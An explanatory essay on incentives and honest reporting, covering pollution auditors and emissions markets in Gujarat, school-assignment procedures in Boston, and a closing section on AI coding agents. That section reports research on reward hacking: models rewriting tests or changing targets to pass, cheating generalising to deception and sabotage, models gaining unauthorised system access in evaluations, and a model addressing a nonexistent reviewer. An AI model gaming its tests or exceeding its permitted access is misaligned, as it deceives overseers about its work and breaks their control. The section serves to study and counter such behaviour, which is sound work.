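Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported higher pollution at factories under the new rules than at factories that had hired it themselves, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

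About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at both groups of factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. The difference was mostly in water pollution, and the estimate for air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the overall difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the overall difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had other evidence that the high readings were genuine.

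The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, partly because some factories started far above it. For organic waste in water that received no further treatment, the average backcheck reading was 191 milligrams per litre and the limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is a real improvement but would leave the average factory far over the limit.

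The dirtiest factories cleaned up most because GPCB punished them most severely. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. It did so in less than 10 per cent of its actions against plants that were less than 50 per cent over the limit, so a factory slightly over had little to fear from an honest report.

### Which part of the package worked

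The reform changed both rules and rewards, but only for the auditors. The factories faced the same limits and penalties as before.

| Part | What changed for the auditor |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Rule: the factory no longer chose who measured it |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Rule and reward: the factory no longer paid, and the fee was higher |
| Backchecks | Rule: somebody else measured the auditor's accuracy |
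| Bonus for accuracy (second year) | Reward |

The trial's results can't be used to work out how much each part contributed, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would not have worked alone. Without backchecks, an auditor could have kept the higher fee and invented the readings. If factories had still chosen their auditors, a reputation for leniency would have remained valuable despite the backchecks. If auditors had been randomly assigned at the old price, that price would not have covered the cost of taking samples.

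The bonus began a year after the other changes, which gives some evidence about its effect. Reported pollution at factories under the new rules fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. The comparison group showed no similar jump. But the researchers had also shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, so some of the jump could have come from auditors learning how closely they were being watched.

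Pay for accuracy was probably only part of the explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit than skipping it, while the gap between the best and worst pay in the second year was only 17,500 rupees. An auditor who cared only about that gap would have kept inventing readings. Fear of losing a certificate, or future work under the scheme, probably gave auditors the rest of the incentive. Auditors in the comparison group reported more accurately if one of their other factories had recently had a backcheck, which hints at the same effect.

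### More inspections with the same information

Over the same period, the researchers tested the simpler response of inspecting factories more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), the regulator doubled the inspection rate for a random group of plants and had to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. An early version, Pande (2014), reports that these plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards, but that the effects on more important outcomes were weaker.

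The extra visits often went to plants that GPCB had little reason to punish. When officials chose which plants to inspect, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while those they expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate from a model of the regulator's behaviour that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. In their 2014 working paper, they estimate that an extra inspection cost a plant about half as much, on average, as an ordinary one.

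Random assignment therefore helped in the auditor trial, where it stopped factories that wanted a favourable report from choosing their own auditors. It did little in the trial of extra inspections, where it replaced the judgement of officials who had some idea where the worst pollution was. Those officials still had poor information, however, and the 2018 paper concludes that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

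### A market for soot

Better monitoring came from continuous emissions monitors, which record the particulates leaving a chimney at all times. GPCB required them at large plants around Surat, where Greenstone, Pande and colleagues used them to run the world's first market in particulate emissions (*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?*, 2025). The experiment covered 318 plants, most of them textile factories and nearly all burning coal or lignite. The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to the market and left the other 156 under the existing limits on concentration. Both groups had monitors.

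GPCB capped the total mass of particulates that plants in the market could emit. The cap started at 280 tonnes a month, and GPCB lowered it in steps to 170 after seeing better data and low permit prices. Each permit allowed one kilogram of emissions and expired after four to six weeks. GPCB gave plants 80 per cent of the permits free, in proportion to the heat capacity of their equipment, and auctioned the rest. Plants could then trade permits with each other in weekly auctions, at prices between 5 and 100 rupees per kilogram.

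At the end of each period, a plant had a week to buy any permits it still needed. After that, it paid 200 rupees for every kilogram it was short, out of a deposit it had made in advance. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456 and was fined 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the missing permits would have cost. It had also failed to post its deposit, so GPCB ordered it to close until it had paid both the fine and the deposit.

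A plant might also have tried to avoid a fine by switching off its monitor, so GPCB filled any gap in the data with an estimate of emissions that became more punitive as the gaps grew. This gave plants in the market a stronger reason than plants outside it to keep their monitors running.

Greenstone and colleagues illustrate the gains from trade with two real plants under invented names. Suppose each may emit 1,090 kilograms. At that level, one more kilogram of cleaning would cost Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles about 14. If they can trade, a price of 11.25 rupees keeps total emissions the same:

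| | Emissions without trade | Emissions with trade | Gain from trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surat Polyfilm | 1,090 kg | 366 kg | 2,533 rupees |
| Mahadev Textiles | 1,090 kg | 1,814 kg | 1,279 rupees |

Surat Polyfilm cleans more and sells 724 permits to Mahadev, which pays less for them than it would have paid to clean. The regulator does not need to know either plant's costs.

Plants in the market held enough permits in 99 per cent of cases, or 97 per cent without the extra permits that GPCB granted to closed plants after the COVID-19 lockdown. Before the market, 66 per cent of the same plants met the concentration limit, but that was a different test, which plants could not pass by buying permits.

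The market reduced particulate emissions by 20 to 30 per cent compared with the other group, depending on how the researchers filled gaps in the monitors' data. They could not test whether plants polluted more while their monitors were off, but they found that the estimated reduction would be much smaller only if plants in the market had polluted at a much higher rate than the others during those gaps.

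Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market cut the running costs of pollution control by 11 per cent for the same level of emissions. They worked out each plant's costs from its bids for permits, assuming that a bid shows what it would cost the plant to remove one more kilogram of particulates. The saving excludes the monitors, which cost about $5,000 per plant a year. If the market covered all 906 eligible plants in Surat and cut emissions by 30 per cent, each plant would save an estimated $648 a year on cleaning. That is less than the monitors cost, so the whole system would cost more than the old one. The case for the market therefore depends on cleaner air helping people live longer. Greenstone and colleagues value this benefit at about 25 to more than 200 times the costs. The range is wide mostly because studies disagree about how many deaths particulates cause.

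### Does a price work once the measurement can be trusted?

The evidence supports part of a simple reading of the trials, in which inaccurate audits made regulation ineffective, better monitors solved that problem, and a price on pollution could then work.

| Trial | Change in measurement | Consequences for the factory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors | More accurate | Same penalties as before | Pollution fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants |
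| Extra random inspections | More frequent | Same penalties as before | Slightly better compliance |
| Monitors alone | Continuous | GPCB could not use the readings to impose penalties | No change in emissions |
| Market | Both groups had monitors | Permits and automatic fines | Emissions fell by 20–30 per cent |

The third trial took place before the market opened. Monitors alone made no difference because the law accepted only samples taken in person as grounds for a penalty. Accurate measurement therefore reduced pollution only when the regulator could act on it. In the audit trial, GPCB could act without a market because it already punished extreme polluters and the new reports gave it better evidence.

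The market trial doesn't isolate the effect of a price. Besides letting plants trade, it replaced a limit on concentration with one on total mass, and discretionary penalties with automatic fines. GPCB also tightened the cap during the trial. In Weitzman's terms, the market fixed the quantity and trading set the price, so much of the fall in emissions may have come from the strict cap and automatic fines. To separate these effects, GPCB could give a third group of plants the same monitors, the same fines and a fixed, non-tradable emissions allowance. The 11 per cent saving is better evidence for the effect of the price because it compares costs at equal emissions, but it comes from a model rather than the plants' accounts.

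The market probably would not have worked with the old auditors, though nobody has tried this and there is no direct evidence. It would have given factories one more reason to falsify their readings, because a factory could have paid an auditor to report low emissions and then sold the permits it appeared not to need. The buyer would have used those permits to emit more, and total pollution would have risen above the cap while every plant seemed to comply.

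Factories also have some control over the monitors, since they calibrated their own devices before trading began. If permits became much more expensive, plants would gain more from tampering, and GPCB might need surprise checks on the monitors like those it used on the auditors.

### Whether the audit rules would last and work elsewhere

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated the audit reform's costs at about $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300. The costs include only equipment for reducing pollution, not the expense of running it.

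Keeping the reform going is harder than running a trial. The researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from money raised for the study. For the rules to last, GPCB or another body would have to assign and pay the auditors, perhaps funding them with a fixed levy on each factory. Factories would then have a reason to lobby whoever made the assignments. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the technicians doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors. The two-year trial was probably too short for such collusion to develop.

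Factories could still avoid an audit under the new rules. In each year of the trial, about 30 per cent of the factories under these rules submitted no report, much as before, and there are signs that very dirty plants were among the most likely not to submit one.

The market is more likely to last. GPCB extended it to the plants in the comparison group after the trial, and the podcast *Reducing air pollution* reports that many of them had asked to join. Gujarat has begun setting up a second market in Ahmedabad, and neighbouring Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide, according to the SciDev.Net article *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter*.

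Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a summary for managers, applies the audit result to companies that rely on inspections of their suppliers' factories. It says audits were 80 per cent more likely to be falsely favourable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. This understates the difference in the trial. False passes fell by 80 per cent under the new rules, so they were about five times as common under the old ones. A company buying from many suppliers could copy most of the reform by hiring the auditors itself, but it would also have to be willing to drop a supplier that failed. GPCB had already shown that it would punish factories. In the year before the trial, it cut off the water or power of about 10 per cent of those in the study.

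In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly, and they think the same conflict of interest exists in financial accounting and credit rating. Backchecks would be harder to do in finance. A technician can test the same chimney again ten days later with the same equipment, but a second accountant would first have to learn the company's books and might honestly disagree about what a doubtful loan is worth. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for several years at a time, so that they do not have to learn a new client's accounts every year.

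## School assignment in Boston and rules that make honesty safe

Until 2005, the public schools in Boston, Massachusetts, assigned pupils by a procedure that gave many families a reason to misstate their preferences when ranking schools. The School Committee, which governs the city's schools, could not have punished false rankings because it had no way to identify them, whereas in Gujarat a technician could retest a chimney and catch an auditor who had misreported it. The committee instead changed the procedure so that a false ranking no longer helped.

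### Procedures that turn reports into outcomes

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies such changes. A designer wants an outcome that depends on things only the participants know, such as which school a child would like or what a painting is worth to a buyer. The designer chooses a procedure that turns participants' reports into an outcome, and expects each of them to report whatever serves them best, true or not.

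Suppose a buyer values a painting at $100. If the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, the buyer should bid less than $100. If the winner pays only the second-highest bid, the buyer can safely bid $100. Bidding $90 instead would change the result only if the highest rival bid fell between $90 and $100, and the buyer would then miss the chance to get the painting for less than $100. Bidding $110 would change the result only by making the buyer win and pay more than $100. The second kind of auction is *strategy-proof*, which means that no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

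A general result called the revelation principle explains why designers look for honest procedures. If a designer can achieve an outcome with any procedure when every participant responds to it as well as possible, the designer can also achieve it by asking people for their preferences and making honesty a best response. The designer does this by building the participants' strategies into the procedure. If a buyer who values the painting at $100 would have bid $60 in the first auction, the auctioneer can ask for values and enter a bid of $60 for anyone who reports $100, so the buyer has no reason to lie.

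Under the revelation principle, honesty may be the best response only when everyone else is honest, which is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness. The designer also has to know how people would have played the original procedure, including what they believe about each other, and has to assume that they would have played it well. Honesty is also safe only if the designer uses the answers for nothing else. The contact-lens company that raised quotas after good results, for example, gave its salespeople a reason to hide how much they could sell.

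### Three students and three seats

Boston had over 60,000 pupils in almost 140 schools, according to *The Boston Public School Match* by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues. Families of children entering certain grades ranked the schools they wanted. Each school gave priority to siblings of its current pupils and, for half of its seats, to children living within walking distance. Lottery numbers broke ties.

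The old procedure first filled as many seats as it could from students' first choices, in order of priority. It then offered the remaining seats to students who had ranked those schools second, and so on down the lists. Each assignment was final.

Suppose schools X, Y and Z have one seat each. Students A and B both prefer X, then Y, then Z, while C prefers Y, then X, then Z. X gives priority to A, then B, then C. Y gives priority to B, then C, then A. If all three submit honest lists, the old procedure works as follows:

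1. A and B apply to X, and A gets the seat. C applies to Y and gets it.
2. B's second choice is Y, which is already full, although B has higher priority there than C.
3. B gets the seat at Z.

B could have done better by ranking Y first. B and C would then have competed for Y in the first step, and B would have won.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley first studied in 1962, makes every seat provisional until the end. A student who loses a seat applies to the next school on their list, and that school compares the new applicant with the students it is already holding. With the same honest lists:

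1. A and B apply to X, which holds A and rejects B. C applies to Y, which holds C.
2. B applies to Y. B has higher priority there, so Y holds B and rejects C.
3. C applies to X, which keeps A.
4. C applies to Z and gets the seat. Nobody is left without one, so all the assignments become final.

| Procedure | B's list | A's school | B's school | C's school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Boston procedure | Honest | X | Z | Y |
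| Old Boston procedure | Y first | X | Y | Z |
| Deferred acceptance | Honest | X | Y | Z |

Under deferred acceptance, B can rank the schools honestly and still get the seat at Y. Previously, B could get that seat only by hiding a preference for X. C, who got the seat under the old procedure when B was honest, now loses it.

### Why a false list does not help

Under deferred acceptance, a school chooses between applicants by priority alone, regardless of whether they ranked it first or fifth. B therefore loses nothing by trying X first. Applying to Y earlier would not help, because a school rejects a student only when higher-priority students have filled its seats, and it never replaces those students with lower-priority ones.

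Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and separately Alvin Roth, proved in the early 1980s that a student cannot get a better seat by submitting a false list to set off a different chain of rejections.

The guarantee holds only if students can list as many schools as they like. If each student could list only one, B would again have to choose Y over X. New York City limited the length of its lists, so its version of deferred acceptance was not fully strategy-proof. The guarantee also does not cover schools that have their own preferences, but in Boston the district set the priorities. A family could still gain by giving a false address near a popular school, but that would be fraud, and the district can check addresses.

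### How families played the old procedure

Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (2003) drew attention to the weaknesses of Boston's procedure, and after the *Boston Globe* reported on them, the district invited the two economists and their colleagues to a meeting. Some staff doubted that parents would misstate their preferences. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the staff named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every family nearby ranked it first, the staff said of course not, because you couldn't get in without priority.

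The district then gave the researchers its records, which they analysed in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006). The official school guide had told parents who wanted a better chance to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group in the city's West Zone told its members to rank a popular school first only if they ranked a "safe" one second.

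Many families followed such advice. In 2001–02 the Lyndon had 50 places, and 151 families ranked it first but only 45 ranked it second. The other elementary schools in the zone had a proportionally much smaller drop, from 839 first choices to 655 second choices. The gap between first and second choices tended to be larger at schools that had been oversubscribed the year before, which suggests that families were considering how hard each school was to get into.

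Other families did not know how to rank schools strategically. Under the old procedure, ranking a school second was always a mistake if more students ranked it first than it had seats, whatever the family preferred. The Timilty, a middle school open to the whole city, had 263 seats and 618 first-choice applicants, so the 536 students who ranked it second had no chance of getting in.

Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues used this mistake to measure the harm without knowing anyone's true preferences. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19 per cent) listed oversubscribed schools as both their first and second choices. Of these, 782 got none of the schools they listed. When the researchers reran the procedure without each student's wasted second choice, 63 of the 782 got a school they had listed.

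That is only 0.4 per cent of all students, but it counts one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. When the researchers deleted the first choice instead, 308 of the 782 got a listed school. Some of those families may have thought their first choice was worth the risk, so the 308 cannot all be counted as mistakes. Both figures are approximate because the researchers' reconstruction of the assignments differed from the district's results for about 6 to 8 per cent of students.

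### The School Committee's decision

In May 2005 the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, recommended deferred acceptance to the School Committee, which adopted it in July. He argued mainly that families could list their true choices without risking their chance of a place, and also that the change would reduce the harm to parents who did not strategise or did so badly. The district expected to give parents simpler advice and to learn which schools they really wanted. At a public hearing, a parent who had been through the process 12 times with four children described having to tell others, "don't make your first choice your first choice."

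The old procedure had looked successful because between 77 and 86 per cent of students, depending on their grade, got the school they ranked first. Families could raise that figure by giving up on the schools they liked best and ranking others first. The researchers calculated that, from the same ranked lists, 77.9 per cent of elementary pupils would get their stated first choice under the old procedure and 73.7 per cent under deferred acceptance. A district that judged procedures by this measure would have kept the old one, even though it encouraged gaming.

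Several procedures are strategy-proof, so that property alone could not determine the choice. A pure lottery is strategy-proof because it does not use people's preferences. A community task force had recommended another strategy-proof procedure, top trading cycles, which lets students exchange their priorities.

Suppose A now prefers Y to X, B and C prefer X to Y, and all three like Z least. The priority order is A, C, B at X and B, A, C at Y. Under deferred acceptance, C displaces B at X, B displaces A at Y, and A displaces C at X. A and B each get their second choice, and C ends up at Z. Top trading cycles would let A and B trade their priorities and both get their first choice, while C would still end up at Z. But B would have a seat at X for which C had higher priority. Payzant thought that some priorities, such as those for siblings, should not be open to trade.

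The reform changed how Boston used families' school rankings to assign students. Families could still submit any list they liked, whereas a restriction that substitutes for pay can do so by closing off competing activities.

### Who gained from the old rules

In the three-student example, C has good reason to prefer the old procedure as long as B stays honest. Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, found the same conflict in a general model where sincere families list their true preferences and sophisticated families choose the best list given what others do. Under the old procedure, sincere students in effect lose priority to sophisticated ones. That procedure may have several stable patterns of play. In the one that is best for students, every sophisticated student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance.

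A district could try to remove this advantage by teaching every family to strategise. In the appendix to *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda consider a model where all students rank the schools alike, schools have strict priorities and everyone has complete information. They show that a naive student who learns to strategise cannot end up worse off, and nobody else can end up better off. Lessons in strategy would therefore redistribute seats without improving the assignment for everyone.

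But sincere families do not always lose from the old procedure. Real schools often give many applicants the same priority, which makes luck more important. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) model large districts of this kind and find that, among both sincere and sophisticated students, many prefer the old procedure and many prefer the new one.

### Letting families show how much they care

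Some Boston parents defended strategising. One told a public hearing that the new system "takes away the little power that parents have to prioritize". Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2011) formalise this objection. Deferred acceptance uses only the order of a family's choices, but under the old procedure a family could show how strong its preferences were by deciding whether to risk its first choice on a popular school.

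Their 2009 working version has an example with three students, three schools with one seat each, and no priorities. Everyone ranks the schools in the same order. Two students value the best school at 0.8 and the middle one at 0.2, the third values them at 0.6 and 0.4, and all three value the worst school at 0.

Deferred acceptance with a lottery gives each of the three students an equal chance at each school, which is worth 1/3 to each student. Under the old procedure, the third student does best by misreporting the second-best school as their first choice, and is certain to get it, which is worth 0.4. The other two then each have an even chance at the best school, which is also worth 0.4 to each, so the misreport leaves all three better off than under deferred acceptance.

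The revelation principle implies that an honest procedure could achieve the same result, perhaps by asking families how strongly they feel, but it doesn't guarantee that honesty would be safe whatever other families did. Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda cite a 1990 proof by Lin Zhou that, in general, a procedure that treats similar participants alike cannot both be strategy-proof and capture all gains of this kind.

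The benefit depends on how far families agree about which schools are best. Boston families agreed a lot. At grade 9 in 2007–08, only 8 of 26 schools had more first-choice applicants than places, whereas about 22 would have if tastes had been unrelated. But the main result also assumes that schools have no priorities, a condition that Troyan stresses and that Boston did not meet. With priorities, the old procedure had a different advantage, because families had to give up their neighbourhood priority to try for a popular school elsewhere, which left more places in good schools for children from other areas.

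Seattle used the old procedure until 1999, then switched to deferred acceptance, and returned to a version of the old procedure in 2009.

### The cost of switching in Cambridge

Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, tried to measure what families would lose from a switch in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a version of the old procedure. Children there had priority at the two schools nearest their homes. Families who lived close together but on opposite sides of a priority boundary ranked schools differently, so at least some of them were strategising.

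The researchers treated each list as a choice among lotteries. A family's list gives its child some chance of a place at each school, and if the family is choosing well, no other list would give it a lottery it prefers. By comparing many such choices, the researchers estimated how much families valued each school, measured by how far they would travel. They concluded that 83 per cent of students got their stated first choice but only 72 per cent got their true one.

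They then simulated deferred acceptance with the same preferences. The average student preferred the assignments under the old procedure, by the equivalent of living about 0.08 miles (130 metres) closer to school. The result depends heavily on how well families had played:

| Assumption about families' lists | Average advantage of the old procedure |
|---|---|
| Families choose the best list and judge the competition correctly | 0.078 miles |
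| Families overlook differences between priority groups | 0.035 miles |
| Families judge the competition by the previous year | 0.032 miles |
| Every family lists its true preferences | −0.065 miles |

The 0.032 could easily be due to chance. It is also hard to tell from the lists which assumption is right. About 97 per cent of the lists were consistent with good play, but this is a weak test. Agarwal and Somaini show that almost any list is the best one for some set of preferences.

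In another version of the model, about a third of families were naive and the rest strategised. Even the naive families preferred the old procedure on average, by the equivalent of 0.024 miles, because strategists avoided popular schools and left more places for the naive. But among students who did not qualify for free or reduced-price lunches, about 17 per cent of the naive ended up with no assignment, compared with 6 per cent of the strategists.

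An average gain of 130 metres is small, and the calculation leaves out the time families spend on strategy. Boston's West Zone parents tried to find out how many siblings would enter a school before deciding where to rank it. A district that wanted to spare parents this work, or to protect those who did none of it, could reasonably give up the gain.

### People who misreport anyway

People may still misreport their preferences under a strategy-proof procedure. In 2014, Israel introduced a version of deferred acceptance for graduate psychology programmes and told applicants in several ways to rank programmes honestly. Some programmes had both funded and unfunded places, which applicants ranked separately. Funding was a mark of distinction and came with no conditions, so hardly anyone could have had a reason to prefer an unfunded place in the same programme.

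In *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined 704 lists on which this mistake would be visible. In 137 (19.5 per cent), the applicant ranked an unfunded place above the funded one or left the funded one out. The applicants were educated people making an important decision. They may also have misreported in ways the researchers could not detect. According to the abstract of the published version, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures*, surveys found other kinds of misreporting too.

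Applicants whom no programme would admit were twice as likely to make the mistake. Perhaps they saw no point in asking for funding they never expected to receive. If they were right, the false list did them no harm, but Hassidim and colleagues found that some applicants did lose funded places. The researchers think most of the misreporting came from misunderstanding the procedure.

Such misreporting weakens the claim that deferred acceptance shows officials what families want. It also means that unsophisticated families still need good advice to be fully protected. The Boston researchers worried that parents would keep following the old advice for years, so before the change they ran the new procedure on the old strategic lists. It assigned students much as the old procedure had. If families were slow to trust the new rules, the benefits would come late, but the switch would do little harm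 in the meantime.

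## Penalties, repaired tests and changed instructions for AI coding agents

Boston families learned to game the old school-assignment procedure from other parents and even from the official guide. An AI coding agent can learn to game its tests from training, which reinforces whatever scores well. Its developer can penalise the gaming, remove bad examples from the training data, repair the tests or change the instructions.

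### How a coding model can pass without solving the task

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. A *coding agent* is a language model that can also open and edit files and run programs.

Developers often train such a model in two stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they adjust the weights so that the model imitates examples of good work. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each problem several times, and a program tests every attempt and scores it 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make passing attempts more likely. Nobody has to read the code, so a company can train a model on thousands of problems this way.

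Tests cover only some of the cases a program has to handle, so a model can pass them with code that recognises the tested inputs, returns the expected answers and gets everything else wrong. If the model can edit the test files, it can rewrite them so that any code passes. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) class test rewriting as an attack on the environment through which people supervise the model, and as a more advanced form of gaming than exploiting a weak test.

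The problem is older than language models. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The system circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race.

### Why training differs from paying

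A salesperson on commission can stop gaming the plan as soon as the employer changes it. In contrast, a training algorithm uses a model's score to adjust its weights, and the model keeps those weights after the scoring stops. If cheating scored well in training, the model may therefore cheat for customers who don't score it. People's behaviour can also outlast an incentive. In Haifa, for example, parents kept arriving late after day-care centres dropped the fine for lateness.

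Training a model on one task can also affect how it does others. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog gives the example of a medical program that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of recognising the disease. It looked accurate on its training images. Similarly, a coding model may learn to pursue whatever its grader rewards, which produces good code only where the grader is reliable.

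The research group EleutherAI trained models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 types not included in the training. The group's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that two of the models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, each found about 35 per cent of the new exploits when asked to look for them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent, so two models can be equally able to cheat but differ greatly in how often they do.

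Some of the economics of pay does not apply to training AI models. An employer may keep commissions low because it has to compensate staff for effort and risk, but a developer does not have to compensate a model for either. Many training algorithms compare attempts with each other, so doubling every score changes little. The developer mainly has to make sure that honest solutions score higher than ones that cheat.

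### Four responses in a number game

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared four responses in a setting where they could check exactly whether a model had solved the problem. The model must combine several numbers, using each once, to reach a target. One file holds the numbers, the target and a space for the answer, and a second holds the test. The model returns both files.

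In one problem, models had to make 57 from the numbers 6, 10, 83 and 96, for example with 83 − 96/6 − 10. One model failed to find a solution and changed the target to 175, which it could reach with 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Another replaced the test with one that accepted any answer, and both passed. Khalifa and colleagues also checked every answer against the original problem, and counted an attempt as reward hacking if it passed the test in the returned file but failed this second check.

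The researchers first trained eight small, publicly available models by reinforcement learning alone. Six got better at the game without learning to cheat. The researchers then started again with those six, but had them imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to select examples, and about 1.2 per cent of these, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

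After imitating these examples, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, peaking at 80 to 90 per cent of attempts. Llama 3.1-8B was trained on the same examples but hardly ever cheated, so a developer can't assume that one model's result will hold for another.

The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the tests it could see, the share that used an exploit rose from 3 per cent before any of this training to 38 per cent after it. The model had overwritten the test in the number game, but on HumanEval it wrote code to fit the answers the tests expected. These rates are less certain than those from the number game because an AI monitor judged which solutions were exploits, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

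Khalifa and colleagues tried the four responses on Qwen2.5-7B, the model most prone to cheating:

| Response | What changed | Cheating | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid cheating in the instructions | Instructions | Below 20% | About 40% with a mild ban, none with a strict one |
| Tell the model to cheat in training, then remove that instruction | Instructions | Below 20% once the instruction is gone | Fell early, then partly recovered |
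| Deduct 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for a cheat | Reward | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Remove cheats from the examples before training | Training data | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

All four methods held the rate of cheating below 20 per cent, but only the deductions and the filtered examples preserved the model's ability to play the game. The changed instructions probably failed to do so because they left the scores alone. A cheat still scored as much as a correct answer, so the scoring did not favour correct answers. The model told to cheat did so in nearly every training attempt and so got little practice at arithmetic. The strict ban's effect is harder to explain, because the model stopped solving problems as well as cheating.

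### How a deduction changes what the model learns

Khalifa and colleagues used an algorithm that compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, of which two are correct, four are cheats and two fail without cheating. The table shows how far each kind scores above or below the average of the eight.

| Deduction for a cheat | Correct answer | Cheat | Honest failure |
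|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.25 | +0.375 | +0.125 | −0.625 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.75 | +0.625 | −0.125 | −0.375 |

Training makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that score above average. It reinforces cheating as strongly as solving the problem when there is no deduction for cheating, but discourages cheating when the deduction is 0.75.

This works only if some attempts are correct. On a problem the model never solves, cheating scores higher than an honest failure at every deduction in the table, so training still reinforces it. Partial deductions should therefore work best on problems the model can at least sometimes solve, and Qwen2.5-7B could learn to solve most of these. Deducting the full point would make cheating score no higher than an honest failure. In this game, that would not require better detection, because comparing the files before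 and after reveals every cheat.

Increasing the deductions also reduced Qwen2.5-7B's exploit rate outside the game, from 38 to 15 per cent on HumanEval and from 14 to 3 per cent on a set of harder problems.

Developers rarely have such a reliable detector, because programmers often have good reasons to edit tests, and a cheat in a long project may involve several files and many steps. Filtering avoids the need to watch for cheats throughout training, but somebody has to check the examples thoroughly once, and a partial clean-up may not be enough. In a smaller set of 2,000 examples, cutting the share of cheats from 20 to 5 per cent only delayed cheating by another model, Llama 3.2-3B, which reached a cheating rate of about 80 per cent in both cases.

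### Telling the model that a shortcut is acceptable

Permission to cheat did badly in the number game, but it had a different purpose in research published in late 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and its misconduct spread to deception and sabotage. Strict instructions against cheating made this wider misconduct more likely, while telling the model that cheating was acceptable reduced it.

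One explanation is that the instructions affect what a model learns from a successful cheat. If cheating is forbidden but still scores well, training rewards the model for breaking a rule. A model that is allowed to cheat earns the same score without disobeying, so training is less likely to make it disobedient in general.

Khalifa and colleagues measured how often a model cheated on tests and how many problems it really solved, while Anthropic's researchers measured whether a model that had learned to cheat on tests would then misbehave elsewhere. A permissive instruction can succeed by Anthropic's measure and fail by Khalifa's, because a model may cheat in training and get worse at its task, yet still be less likely to sabotage anything. Khalifa and colleagues also used a small model and an invented game, whereas Anthropic used its own training tasks.

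For a developer who mainly wants working code, the number game results support using deductions and filtering. Permission is more useful as a precaution against loopholes that nobody has found, because a developer can give it without detecting each cheat. The risk with permission is that a user's request might happen to resemble the instruction and bring the cheating back, since Qwen2.5-7B cheated almost every time it received the instruction and hardly ever without it.

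### Repairing the tests

A developer who repairs a faulty test stops rewarding the cheat. The most informative figures come from Anthropic, which described its repairs after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes those incidents to failures in its own security and to two faults in the models, including a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

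Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026) reports an earlier repair, made in February during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing comments to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none. It had also learned to pile up caveats because a reward meant to encourage honesty gave points for them. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier and changed the training task before continuing. This erased what the model had learned in those three days, which an employer can't do with staff.

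By spring, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could check them. Each environment was a task with its own files, tools and scoring program. In April, Anthropic stopped changing the environments for about a month and reviewed them all. More than 10 per cent had a fault that Anthropic had to correct before using them again. Human reviewers had dismissed some warnings as false alarms.

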